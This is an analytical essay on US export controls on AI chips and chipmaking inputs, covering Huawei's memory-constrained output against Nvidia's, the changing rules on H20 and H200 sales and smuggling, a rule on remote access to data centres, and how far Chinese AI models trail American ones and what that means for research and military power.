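Linking chips together can help Huawei use them better, but it also concentrates a scarce supply in a few places. McGuire told ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that what counts is total computing power, which is the quality of the chips times their quantity. The 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM would fill only 29 of the largest Atlas 950 SuperPoDs. Huawei is also deploying and testing a cluster that would hold 256,000 chips at full size, according to Jiemian News. That is more than the 240,000 950DTs, and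 the cluster would have the computing power of about 130,000 H100s.

### Forecasts for 2027 and after

Forecasts differ over how much memory Huawei will get, but all of them put it far behind Nvidia. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* made deliberately generous assumptions about Huawei's output: 800,000 chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. It called the 2025 figure double the highest public estimate, although the figure matches the estimates from Patel and colleagues and Epoch AI. Even with these assumptions, CFR found that Huawei's computing output would fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027.

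Epoch AI instead bases its estimate on the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). It uses SemiAnalysis's forecast that CXMT will increase its HBM wafer starts from 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 a month at the end of 2028. It also expects Huawei's share of CXMT's output to fall to 65% as other Chinese chip designers compete for it.

| Forecast | Main assumption | Huawei's computing output |
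|---|---|---|
| CFR, 2027 | Four million chips | 2% of Nvidia's |
| Epoch AI, 2028 | Chinese HBM only | About 1% of Nvidia's |
| Epoch AI, 2028 | Ten times as much smuggled HBM as Chinese HBM | About 11% of Nvidia's |
| Epoch AI, 2030 | China makes 18 times as many HBM wafers as in 2026 | 12–18% of Nvidia's 2028 output |

An Ascend 960 roughly equals one H100, so Epoch AI's first forecast for 2028 works out to about a million chips, a quarter of the number CFR allowed for in 2027. Epoch AI includes the smuggling case to test the limit, but it would require more than $40 billion of memory, which Epoch AI calls implausible.

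SMIC's wafer capacity limits Huawei less than the supply of HBM does. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC's capacity for 7 nm and finer chips to reach 80,000 wafers a month in 2027, enough for tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if SMIC made nothing else. They estimated that with enough HBM, Huawei could have made more than five million 910Cs in 2026. Those would be equivalent to about four million H100s, or 17% of Nvidia's output, compared with less than 4% under the HBM shortage.

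That is the best available estimate of how much the memory shortage reduces Huawei's output, but it probably overstates the effect of the HBM control. Five million 910Cs would need 40 million stacks, and memory makers cannot meet demand from their other customers. Without the control, either Huawei would have received fewer stacks than that or Nvidia would have received less memory. In the second case, withholding HBM from China helps the leader both by limiting Huawei's production and by leaving more memory for Nvidia.

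The forecasts depend just as much on Nvidia's growth. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's output to rise from 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to nearly 100 million in 2028, while Huawei's reaches about one million if it uses only Chinese memory. The gap widens so much because Nvidia keeps advancing while the controls hold Huawei back, which was the aim of Sullivan's policy.

After 2028, better memory will help Huawei less. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead in usable HBM to shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. Over the same period, it expects Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte to grow from 2.7 times to nine times. SMIC's older manufacturing process would then become the main obstacle. Huawei plans to stack processor dies in its Ascend chips from 2030, but large dies make this difficult. At the defect density in the worked example, 12% of 800 mm² dies would work, and both dies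 would work in only about 1% of stacks made from two untested dies.

Huawei's output in 2028 is 3.2% of Nvidia's when measured by memory bandwidth, a higher share than when measured by computing power. New kinds of AI models that need less bandwidth would also let Huawei make more use of cheap memory, though Nvidia could use those models too. Xu expects the worldwide shortage of AI hardware to end around 2029 and China's to last somewhat longer, according to Jiemian News. Until then, he said, Huawei will sell as many chips as it can make.

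## Selling, withholding and smuggling finished AI chips

Huawei can sell every AI chip it makes partly because Chinese companies cannot freely buy better ones from Nvidia. American policy on these sales has been far less consistent than its policy on chipmaking tools. Since 2022, the US government has banned sales of Nvidia's best chips to China, allowed weaker versions, banned those too, and then approved a chip more capable than the weaker versions. The Chinese government objected to the bans for years but now limits the imports itself.

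### Chips built to fit the rules

The October 2022 rule restricted an AI chip only if it exceeded two limits, one on how fast it calculated and one on how fast it exchanged data with other chips. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* explains that the rule stopped Nvidia and AMD from selling their high-end AI chips to China. A chip that exceeded only one limit was still legal, so Nvidia slowed the A100's connections from 600 gigabytes a second to 400 and sold the result as the A800. It did the same to the newer H100 to make the H800. Both modified chips did AI calculations as fast as the originals.

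The slower connections mattered less than BIS had expected, because engineers can arrange training so that chips exchange less data. BIS later judged that the reduced chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability", according to a CSIS report republished by The Republic of Agora (2025). Another CSIS study, *Where the Chips Fall*, faults the 2022 rule for relying too much on connection speed and says BIS underestimated what a buyer could do with large numbers of weaker chips.

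Access Partnership's *Access Alert* reports that BIS dropped the limit on connection speed in October 2023, and that the A800 and H800 became illegal to sell to China without a licence. The revised limits depend on a measure called total processing performance.

### Total processing performance

Total processing performance (TPP) is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform each second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia's H200 performs about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

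989.5 × 16 = 15,832

The chip is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, and 1,979 × 8 also gives 15,832. Multiplying by the number of bits therefore stops a designer from changing the score just by quoting speeds in another format. If the formats give different scores, the highest one counts.

The 2023 rule restricted AI chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. It also restricted some weaker chips based on their performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Otherwise a buyer could have assembled the same computing power from smaller chips that each stayed below the limit.

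Nvidia designed the H20 to fit these rules. One of the tests for weaker chips began at a TPP of 2,400, and the H20's was just below that, at 2,368. Another test began at a density of 3.2, and the H20's was about 2.9.

| Chip | Trillions of operations a second × bits | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 312 × 16 | 4,992 | 2,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 × 16 | 2,368 | 4,000 |
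| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 2,000 × 4 | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989.5 × 16 | 15,832 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 × 16 | 20,912 | 6,000 |
| Nvidia B300 | 13,500 × 4 | 54,000 | 8,000 |

TPP leaves out memory, which was the H20's strength. The H20 has 15% of the H200's TPP but 83% of its memory bandwidth. This makes it a poor chip for training models but quite a good one for running them, because bandwidth matters more for running a model than for training it.

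### From the H20 to the H200

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, citing the chip's memory bandwidth and connections. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for chips it could no longer sell. The government decided in July to allow the sales, and the next month Nvidia agreed to give it 15% of the revenue from them. By then Chinese regulators had summoned the company over alleged security risks, which it denied, and they discouraged firms from buying the chip. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

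President Trump then offered China something much better. In December 2025, after his summit with Xi Jinping, he said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which has almost seven times the H20's TPP. BIS put this into effect on 15 January 2026 with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The MI325X only just qualifies. The seller has to certify, among other things, that:

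- the exports will not delay any American customer's order for its advanced chips;
- making them will not take foundry capacity from similar or better chips for American users;
- shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of its shipments for use in the United States;
- the buyer will screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

An independent American laboratory must also test samples from every shipment in the United States. Only exports from the United States qualify for the easier review. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips have to pass through the United States on their way to China, and the government collects a 25% tariff when they enter the country. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which is probably why the rules route the chips this way.

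### How many H200s China received

Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's Hopper family to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the shipments had stopped, without explaining why, and that the company's forecast included no more of them.

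Nvidia did not give the number of chips, but at an illustrative $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000. That fits AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), which cites a person familiar with the matter as saying that several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s.

The same article, citing two unnamed people, reports that about 600,000 more H200s remained in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. This figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts because, at $30,000 each, the chips would be worth $18 billion, more than seven times the quarter's sales. Nvidia may have sold some of them earlier or may not yet have counted them as sold, or the sources may be wrong.

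Beijing told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others in July that they could get permission to buy limited quantities of the chips for training models, according to a report in The Information cited by AsiaOne. Beijing might approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total. Officials wanted the companies to prioritize Chinese processors for inference (running finished models).

These quantities are large compared with Huawei's output but small compared with Nvidia's. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's 2026 output is equivalent to 23 million H100s and Huawei's to 880,000, a ratio of 26 to 1. An H200 calculates as fast as an H100, so subtracting 80,000 H200s from Nvidia's total and adding them to Huawei's lowers the ratio to about 24. Moving all 600,000 lowers it to 15, though that is less than 3% of Nvidia's output.

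### The case for selling

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued for years that the United States should compete in China. Giving up the market would be "a disservice to our country", he said in an April 2026 interview quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Part of the case is that sales in China would fund research. Huang put the Chinese market at $50 billion a year in 2025. If a company spent an illustrative 10% of its revenue on research, sales of that size would add $5 billion a year to its research budget, which would help it stay ahead of Huawei everywhere else.

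Software provides a less obvious, and probably better, argument for selling chips to China. Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and moving to Huawei's chips means rewriting and retesting code. Chinese developers who keep using CUDA also improve the tools that American companies use. If they have to leave it, they will improve Huawei's software instead, which Huawei can then offer to customers in other countries. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick put this argument more bluntly in July 2025, when he said the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology.

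Selling chips to China would probably also take orders away from Huawei. Huang told Congress in writing on 1 December that shutting out American suppliers could help Huawei gain scale and spread Chinese technological influence, according to *Willful blindness* (Curi, 2026). He accepted that national security must determine which sales the government allows. Some Chinese analysts also expect this effect. Ma Jihua, for example, thinks a long halt in H200 shipments could speed up the move to domestic chips, according to *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026).

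Chinese companies want Nvidia's products. By October 2026 ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million RTX PRO 5500s, graphics cards weak enough to need no licence, worth over $35 billion at list price, according to Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). That is twice the number of AI chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year. Stan's *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (2026) reports that Nvidia blamed "outdated" American curbs for the demand, but may be able to fill only 5% to 10% of the orders. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order* later put the orders at $70 billion and the share that Nvidia could supply at 1%.

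This shortage weakens the argument about research money. If Nvidia can sell nearly everything it makes, a Chinese order mostly replaces someone else's, and losing it costs the company little. The January rule protects American customers from being displaced this way, but not customers in Europe or Japan. The argument will become stronger when supply catches up with demand.

### Whether sales take customers from Huawei

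Opponents of the sales reply that China will buy American chips for as long as it needs them and build its own anyway. Beijing was promoting domestic chips well before the first American ban, and its handling of the H200 also supports their argument. Beijing let in enough H200s to help its best companies train models, but reserved much of the work of running models for Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers. Washington therefore gave China computing power for training, which its controls are chiefly meant to withhold, and got little of the market share that was supposed to make up for it.

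Since memory rather than demand limits Huawei's output, imported chips take few sales from it. AsiaOne reported that by the end of October a server with eight H200s cost more than six million yuan in mainland China, about three times its price a year earlier. When buyers compete this hard for chips, an imported H200 mostly adds to China's computing power instead of replacing a Chinese chip. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* objects to the sales because they give China high-end chips it would not otherwise have.

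The software argument is stronger. A company that trains its models on H200s has a reason to keep its CUDA programmers, even if it runs the finished models on Ascends. But switching to Ascends is getting easier. Tao reports that an open-source project already lists DeepSeek's V4-Pro model as working on several Ascend systems. Washington also cut off the H20 without warning, and H200 shipments stopped less than a year after Trump approved them, so a careful Chinese company would now pay to make its code run on both kinds of chip, even if it preferred Nvidia's.

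### Smuggling and Megaspeed

Some chips reach China without a licence. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because nobody reports the sales. The Financial Times found that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's chips reached China without a licence in the three months after the H20 restriction. If the central estimate is about right, smugglers brought in more chips in 2024 than Nvidia sold under its H200 licences in the quarter to October 2026.

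The largest known investigation concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. It reportedly made $12 billion of deals with Nvidia, and some of the chips may have gone to China (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). At $30,000 each, $12 billion would buy 400,000 chips. That is the most that could have gone to China through Megaspeed, and the true number could be far smaller. Chips that Chinese customers rented in data centres outside China do not count as smuggled.

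Nvidia's defence is that BIS never sent it an "is informed" letter, which would have told it that it needed a licence to ship to Megaspeed. Megaspeed was not on the Entity List either. Nvidia says it stopped all sales to the company of its own accord in June 2025. Commerce Department investigators had asked for Nvidia's records of sales to Megaspeed a month earlier, according to *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026).

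Huang had long assured the public that nobody was diverting Nvidia's chips to China. On 1 December two House committees questioned him in private for about 12 hours. In his prepared statement he said that to the best of his knowledge Megaspeed had diverted no chips, and that Nvidia had complied with the law. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, said that by the end of the day Huang had agreed under oath that some Nvidia chips had reached China. The committee's Republicans said Huang did not know or could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, or what checks Nvidia had made. Brian Mast, the committee's chairman, called this "willful blindness".

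Two days later Huang testified publicly to the Senate Banking Committee about smuggling, the sales to Megaspeed and his undisclosed relationship with one of its former executives. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, also raised reports that Chinese developers were remotely using American chips located in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, asked why the government had let Nvidia put profits ahead of security.

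Officials have to answer part of that question. Meeks wants to know why the administration did not tell Nvidia about its concerns, and Scott has ordered the Commerce Department to preserve its records and asked for a list of its "is informed" letters. If officials suspected Megaspeed and did not restrict it, enforcement failed, and stricter limits on TPP would not have prevented that.

### The rule on remote access

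A Chinese company can also use American chips without owning them. On 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary, wherever it is located, needs a licence to obtain advanced chips (Crowell & Moring, *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau*, 2026). But it could rent time on someone else's chips. Many lawyers doubted that BIS had the power to regulate such rentals. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to give it that power, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*.

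The rule of November 2026 avoids this doubt by regulating the chips instead of the rental service. Morrison Foerster explains that a supplier now needs a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under American arms embargoes. The same applies if a data centre bought its chips for other customers and later starts serving Chinese ones.

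"Significant" means a total TPP of more than 12,000,000, counted across any data centres that work together as one system. Dividing by the TPP of one chip gives the number that a data centre can provide to these customers without a licence:

- H200: 12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758 chips
- B300: 12,000,000 / 54,000 ≈ 222 chips

The threshold is far too low for training leading models, which takes tens of thousands of chips, but high enough for many ordinary business uses. The rule also exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

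Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees an unusually high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports, which gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones. BIS may punish countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or further licence rules, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). BIS also tightened the checks that foundries must make before they produce advanced chips for designers in the countries now covered by the licence requirement.

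The same rule removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, including its control on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. BIS now concentrates on Chinese customers and a few countries through which chips might reach them, rather than sorting the whole world into tiers. This is simpler, but it depends on data centre operators knowing who their customers are and on BIS finding out when they don't.

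The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, although BIS issued it. China's commerce ministry objected the next day that the rule interfered with normal trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries. Beijing opposes American limits on renting Nvidia's chips but restricts imports of the same chips. The two positions are compatible if Beijing wants to decide for itself how much Chinese companies depend on American technology.

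### What chip sales do to Chinese fabs

Chinese companies can buy AI chips from Nvidia or from a domestic designer such as Huawei, whose suppliers include SMIC and CXMT. Selling them Nvidia chips could therefore slow Chinese fabs, as Huang suggests, but only if the imports replace chips that those fabs could have made. Suppose Chinese companies want three million AI chips and Huawei can make 1.5 million. If they import 600,000, Huawei still sells all of its own, and its suppliers gain as much experience as they would have without the imports. If Huawei could make all three million, the same imports would take a fifth of its sales, and SMIC and CXMT would make fewer chips and gain less experience.

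Imports can still hurt Huawei during a shortage by lowering prices. If imports cut the price of each Ascend by an illustrative $2,000, Huawei would earn $3 billion less on 1.5 million chips and have less to spend on its own network of fabs, though state funding could cover the loss.

Sales would hurt Chinese fabs most after the shortage ends, which Huawei's chairman expects to happen in China sometime after 2029. But by then Beijing will need American chips less and have more reason to keep them out. It has already turned down H20 and H200 chips that Chinese companies wanted, so Washington cannot ensure that American chips will compete with Huawei's in China.

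As McGuire argues, a ban on chips works only while Chinese fabs cannot replace what it withholds. Based on estimates from Patel and colleagues and from Epoch AI, the limits on memory and tools may deny China up to three million H100s' worth of computing power a year. If Nvidia sold China $50 billion of B300s at Epoch AI's assumed price of $40,000 each, China would get 1.25 million chips, equal to about 4.3 million H100s by TPP. Both figures are rough, since neither Nvidia nor the memory makers have that much spare supply, but they are of similar size. If either the fab limits or the chip ban were lifted, China could make up for much of what the other withholds, either by eventually producing more chips itself or by importing them.

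Rhodium Group's *All In* called the 2023 rules a bet that time and innovation favour the United States while China tries to replace American technology. The bet can succeed under a steady ban on chips, if the controls on chipmaking tools remain effective. Steady sales might also work, by keeping Chinese developers on Nvidia's software. Alternating between bans and sales is probably worse than either, because each approval adds to China's computing power and each interruption gives Chinese companies another reason to order from Huawei.

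## What the chip shortage has done to Chinese AI and to military power

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce about 26 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026, yet the best Chinese AI models trail the best American ones by only months. The gap is this small partly because Chinese companies also use Nvidia chips, which they have imported, smuggled or rented abroad. The rest of the explanation depends on how much a model's quality depends on the number of chips used to develop it. A better model increases military power only if the armed forces can put it to use.

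### How far Chinese models trail

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap in days. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. For each one, Raschka found when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index of many tests. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot. It scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The top-scoring model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

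The lag depends on which date is used. It was 64 days when Moonshot published the model's weights on 4 November, but about 53 days on 24 October, when Moonshot was already offering the model through its own apps (Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). It will keep growing until a better open model appears.

Official American tests find a larger gap. In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing office, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the best Chinese model it had tested. CAISI (2026) put it eight months behind. The office treats models as students and test tasks as exam questions. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the chance of success is

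p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))).

On CAISI's ability scale, every 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek's model scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 12.5 times as high (3^2.3). On a task that DeepSeek's model has a 50% chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed 93% of the time.

The two models scored almost the same in mathematics. The gap came from abstract reasoning (46% against 79%), an unpublished programming test (44% against 78%) and difficult hacking challenges (32% against 71%). On the tests that DeepSeek chose for its own report, its model looked only two months behind. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, which makes its figure more credible. Developers can tune a model to tests they have seen, and *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison based on 17 benchmarks, also found a larger gap on private tests (eight to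 ten months) than on public ones (four to six).

Governments have measured AI's hacking ability more closely than its other skills. In July the British and American testing offices found Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 significantly below the latest leading models. It scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro did much better. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that on three new simulated networks the Moonshot model matched one Anthropic had released in June, even though Moonshot had deliberately weakened its model's ability to write working attacks.

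| Measurement | Models | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | Best open-weight models | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Open-weight models, hacking only | 4–7 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open-weight models, private tests | 8–10 months |

These comparisons leave out unreleased models. On Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, Fable 5.2 scores 179.4. An internal Anthropic model had already reached 181.8 in September, and another reached 186.3 in November, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The American lead is therefore probably longer than these comparisons show, unless Chinese companies are holding back models of similar strength.

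After four years of chip controls, there is no clear sign that the lag, measured in months, is growing. AISI's estimate of the lag in hacking fell from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months in July 2026. According to 4o4-ai, Nathan Lambert, who follows open models closely, called it "surprising" that the closed companies' advantage in compute had not widened their lead.

### Why months can mislead

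A lag in months can stay the same or shrink while the rival remains just as short of compute. Suppose that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor f each year. A rival that knows the same algorithms but has only 1/r of the leader's training compute will match the leader's current model after

ln r / ln f years.

If r is 5, that takes about 18 months when f is 3 and about eight months when f is 10. Faster algorithmic progress shortens the lag, but the rival still has a fifth of the compute. The newsletter writer thezvi made a similar point in July in *On Kimi K3*, guessing that Kimi K3 was six months behind and adding that "the months are denser now".

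The formula also assumes that the rival learns the leader's methods without delay. Thezvi thinks Kimi K3 is partly distilled, meaning Moonshot trained it on the answers of stronger models. Distillation lets a company with few chips benefit from the compute another company used. It works less well for getting ahead, because the leader has no stronger model to copy.

### Training models and running them

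China can now make enough chips to train one leading model. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train. An Nvidia H100 working at 40% of its top speed (an illustrative figure) does about 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second, so roughly 32,500 of them could do 10²⁶ calculations in 90 days. Huawei's estimated output for 2026 is equivalent to 880,000 H100s, although many of its chips are better suited to running models than to training them.

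But developers need many experiments before the final training run. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In its technical report on the V3.2 model, from late 2025, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower knowledge of the world to having less compute for training. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, gave a 20% or lower chance that a Chinese company would overtake the American leaders within three to five years. He said that serving customers used up most of Alibaba's compute, while OpenAI could devote a huge amount to research. These developers may want an excuse for being behind, but admitting to a shortage doesn't help them impress their investors.

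Lin's complaint shows how training models and running them compete for chips. A company trains a model once but has to run it for every customer, so a popular model can leave its maker with little compute for the next one. DeepSeek temporarily stopped accepting new payments for its programming service in February 2025 because it lacked server capacity. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, limited new subscriptions to its coding assistant in January 2026. Tencent spent less on equipment in 2025 than it had planned because it could not get enough AI chips. American companies also ration their services, so usage limits alone do not show that export controls caused them. The tripled price of H200 servers in mainland China is better evidence, since it reflects a much worse shortage there than elsewhere.

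A shortage of chips to serve customers may also hold back later models. Lambert suggests in *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026) that closed companies could pull ahead by training their models directly on user feedback. A company that has to turn users away gets less of that feedback.

China can be short of useful compute even while many of its data centres sit idle. In March 2025 MIT Technology Review cited Chinese reports that up to 80% of the country's new computing capacity was unused. Local governments and inexperienced investors had rushed to build many of these centres, often far from customers and with chips or networks unsuited to large training runs or fast replies. Some of the waste comes from poor planning, which importing more chips would not have fixed.

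### Whether compute decides who leads

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, argues in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. The article includes the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. According to 机器之心's account of the article, a developer might even stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ calculations in one training run, as AI makes researchers more productive. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, expects progress to speed up even if training runs do not grow much.

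In Kaplan's data, three successive Claude Sonnet models, versions 3.5 to 3.7, had the same pretraining loss, but their scores on the capability index rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5. The gains came after pretraining, mainly from reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model on tasks by rewarding good results. Moonshot used the same approach for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Maier describes as the old Kimi K3 base with much more reinforcement learning.

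Chips matter even in that example, because reinforcement learning also uses a lot of compute. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since developers need it for experiments and for generating training data. The claim about 10²⁶ also covers only most of the year's Claude models, and a reply in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, points out that the largest and strongest ones may have used more.

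*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the compute used to develop 36 algorithmic innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Among the innovations that took significant resources, the compute required doubled every year. Barnett nevertheless doubts that limits on compute would have a dramatic effect on algorithmic progress by themselves, and the fact that DeepSeek-V3 is Chinese supports that view.

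Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives compute a larger role. The evaluation group METR estimated that AI itself caused 80% of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli replies that Anthropic would also have expanded its research compute to keep up with its more productive researchers, and that allowing for this brings AI's share below half. The argument uses a model in which

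speed of progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

If a Chinese company has equally good researchers but a tenth of the compute, it progresses at 0.1^0.45, or about 35%, of the leader's speed. But if AI systems do the research, labour also runs on chips. A tenth of the chips would then mean a tenth of both labour and compute, and the company would progress at only a tenth of the leader's speed.

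A delay now could matter more than the same delay a few years ago, mainly because AI may be speeding up AI research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that Anthropic has already passed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much. At that speed, a rival six months behind misses as much progress as a rival a year behind used to. If the acceleration compounds, the gap could grow too large to close.

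There are good reasons for caution. METR found that OpenAI's pretraining loss has been falling several times faster since early 2026, but the capability index has not sped up as much. The formula also ignores that Chinese companies can copy results they lacked the resources to discover. And large cuts in research compute may cause only modest delays. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that leading companies use at most 15% of their compute to make AI more capable, compared with 64% in its example of a company today. It roughly estimates that this would delay runaway AI progress by a year.

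So far, the chip shortage has probably reduced China's AI research and the number of people and businesses it can serve more than the quality of its best public model. The quality gap could widen later if AI takes over most research and the leading companies reveal less of what they learn. Supporters of denial base their case on that possibility, not on a large existing gap.

### What armed forces use chips for

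Most weapons need reliable chips rather than the newest ones. Missiles, radars and radios use chip designs that can stay in service for decades and have to survive heat, shock or radiation. *Silicon Lifeline* (2022), a report by the British defence think tank the Royal United Services Institute, found at least 450 kinds of foreign component in 27 Russian weapons and other military systems. Many were ordinary commercial parts.

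Even AI on the battlefield may need little compute. Suppose a drone recognises targets with a program that takes 10 billion calculations per image and looks at 30 images a second. It needs 0.3 trillion calculations a second, about 0.03% of an H200's rated speed. Ten thousand such drones would together need about as much computing capacity as three H200s, or 30 if the drones' chips run at a tenth of their rated speed. A controlled data-centre chip would also be too large and use too much power for a small drone.

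Armed forces need advanced chips in quantity mainly in data centres. They can use them to:

- train models on satellite images, intercepted messages and simulated battles;
- search large volumes of intelligence with language models;
- run many AI agents at once to find and exploit weaknesses in computer networks;
- simulate nuclear explosions and hypersonic flight, though this work often needs more precise arithmetic than AI does.

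Public purchasing records give a partial view of what China's military buys. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), by Ryan Fedasiuk and colleagues at CSET, identified 343 AI contracts from 2020. Their main purposes included analysing intelligence, predicting when equipment would need maintenance, and helping autonomous vehicles navigate and recognise targets. *Silicon Twist* (2022), a second CSET study by Fedasiuk and colleagues, found 97 individual AI chips in military purchase records, nearly all of them American designs. Reuters reported in January 2024 that Chinese military bodies and state institutes were still buying restricted Nvidia chips, mostly in small batches. One army unit in Wuxi had sought three A100s and then a single H100.

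These numbers are tiny compared with the hundreds of thousands of chips that China's internet companies want. The military may need few advanced chips, or it may buy more of them through secret contracts or rent computing from civilian companies. Small purchases are also the hardest to stop. China's main nuclear weapons laboratory has been on the Entity List since 1997, but The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that the laboratory had obtained advanced American chips at least a dozen times since 2020.

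A national chip shortage may not affect the military, because Beijing can supply the armed forces first and leave civilian companies with the shortage. If the armed forces wanted computing power equal to 50,000 H100s (an illustrative figure), they would need less than 6% of Huawei's output for 2026.

The controls could still weaken the military indirectly, by delaying the models that civilian companies produce. Reuters found in October 2025 that Chinese military tenders and research increasingly mentioned DeepSeek's models. An army that takes years to adopt new software loses little if its planning assistant is eight months out of date. The same delay could matter a great deal in hacking, because defenders with a stronger model can find and fix weaknesses before an attacker discovers them.

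All of this is inference, since no public study has shown that the controls delayed a particular Chinese weapon, cancelled a programme or made a unit less effective. Such evidence would mostly be secret if it existed, so the lack of it in public doesn't prove that the controls have failed. But a government that uses the controls' military effect to justify large commercial losses is asking the public to accept a benefit that nobody outside government can check.

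### Time for safety, or a faster race

Many supporters of denial also value the lead because it could let American companies slow down. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company would delay training its next leading model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment (making AI behave as its developers intend), according to 机器之心. Six weeks is almost half of the 93-day lead that Raschka measured. A larger lead over China would allow a longer pause, though it would not help a company that also fears losing to an American competitor.

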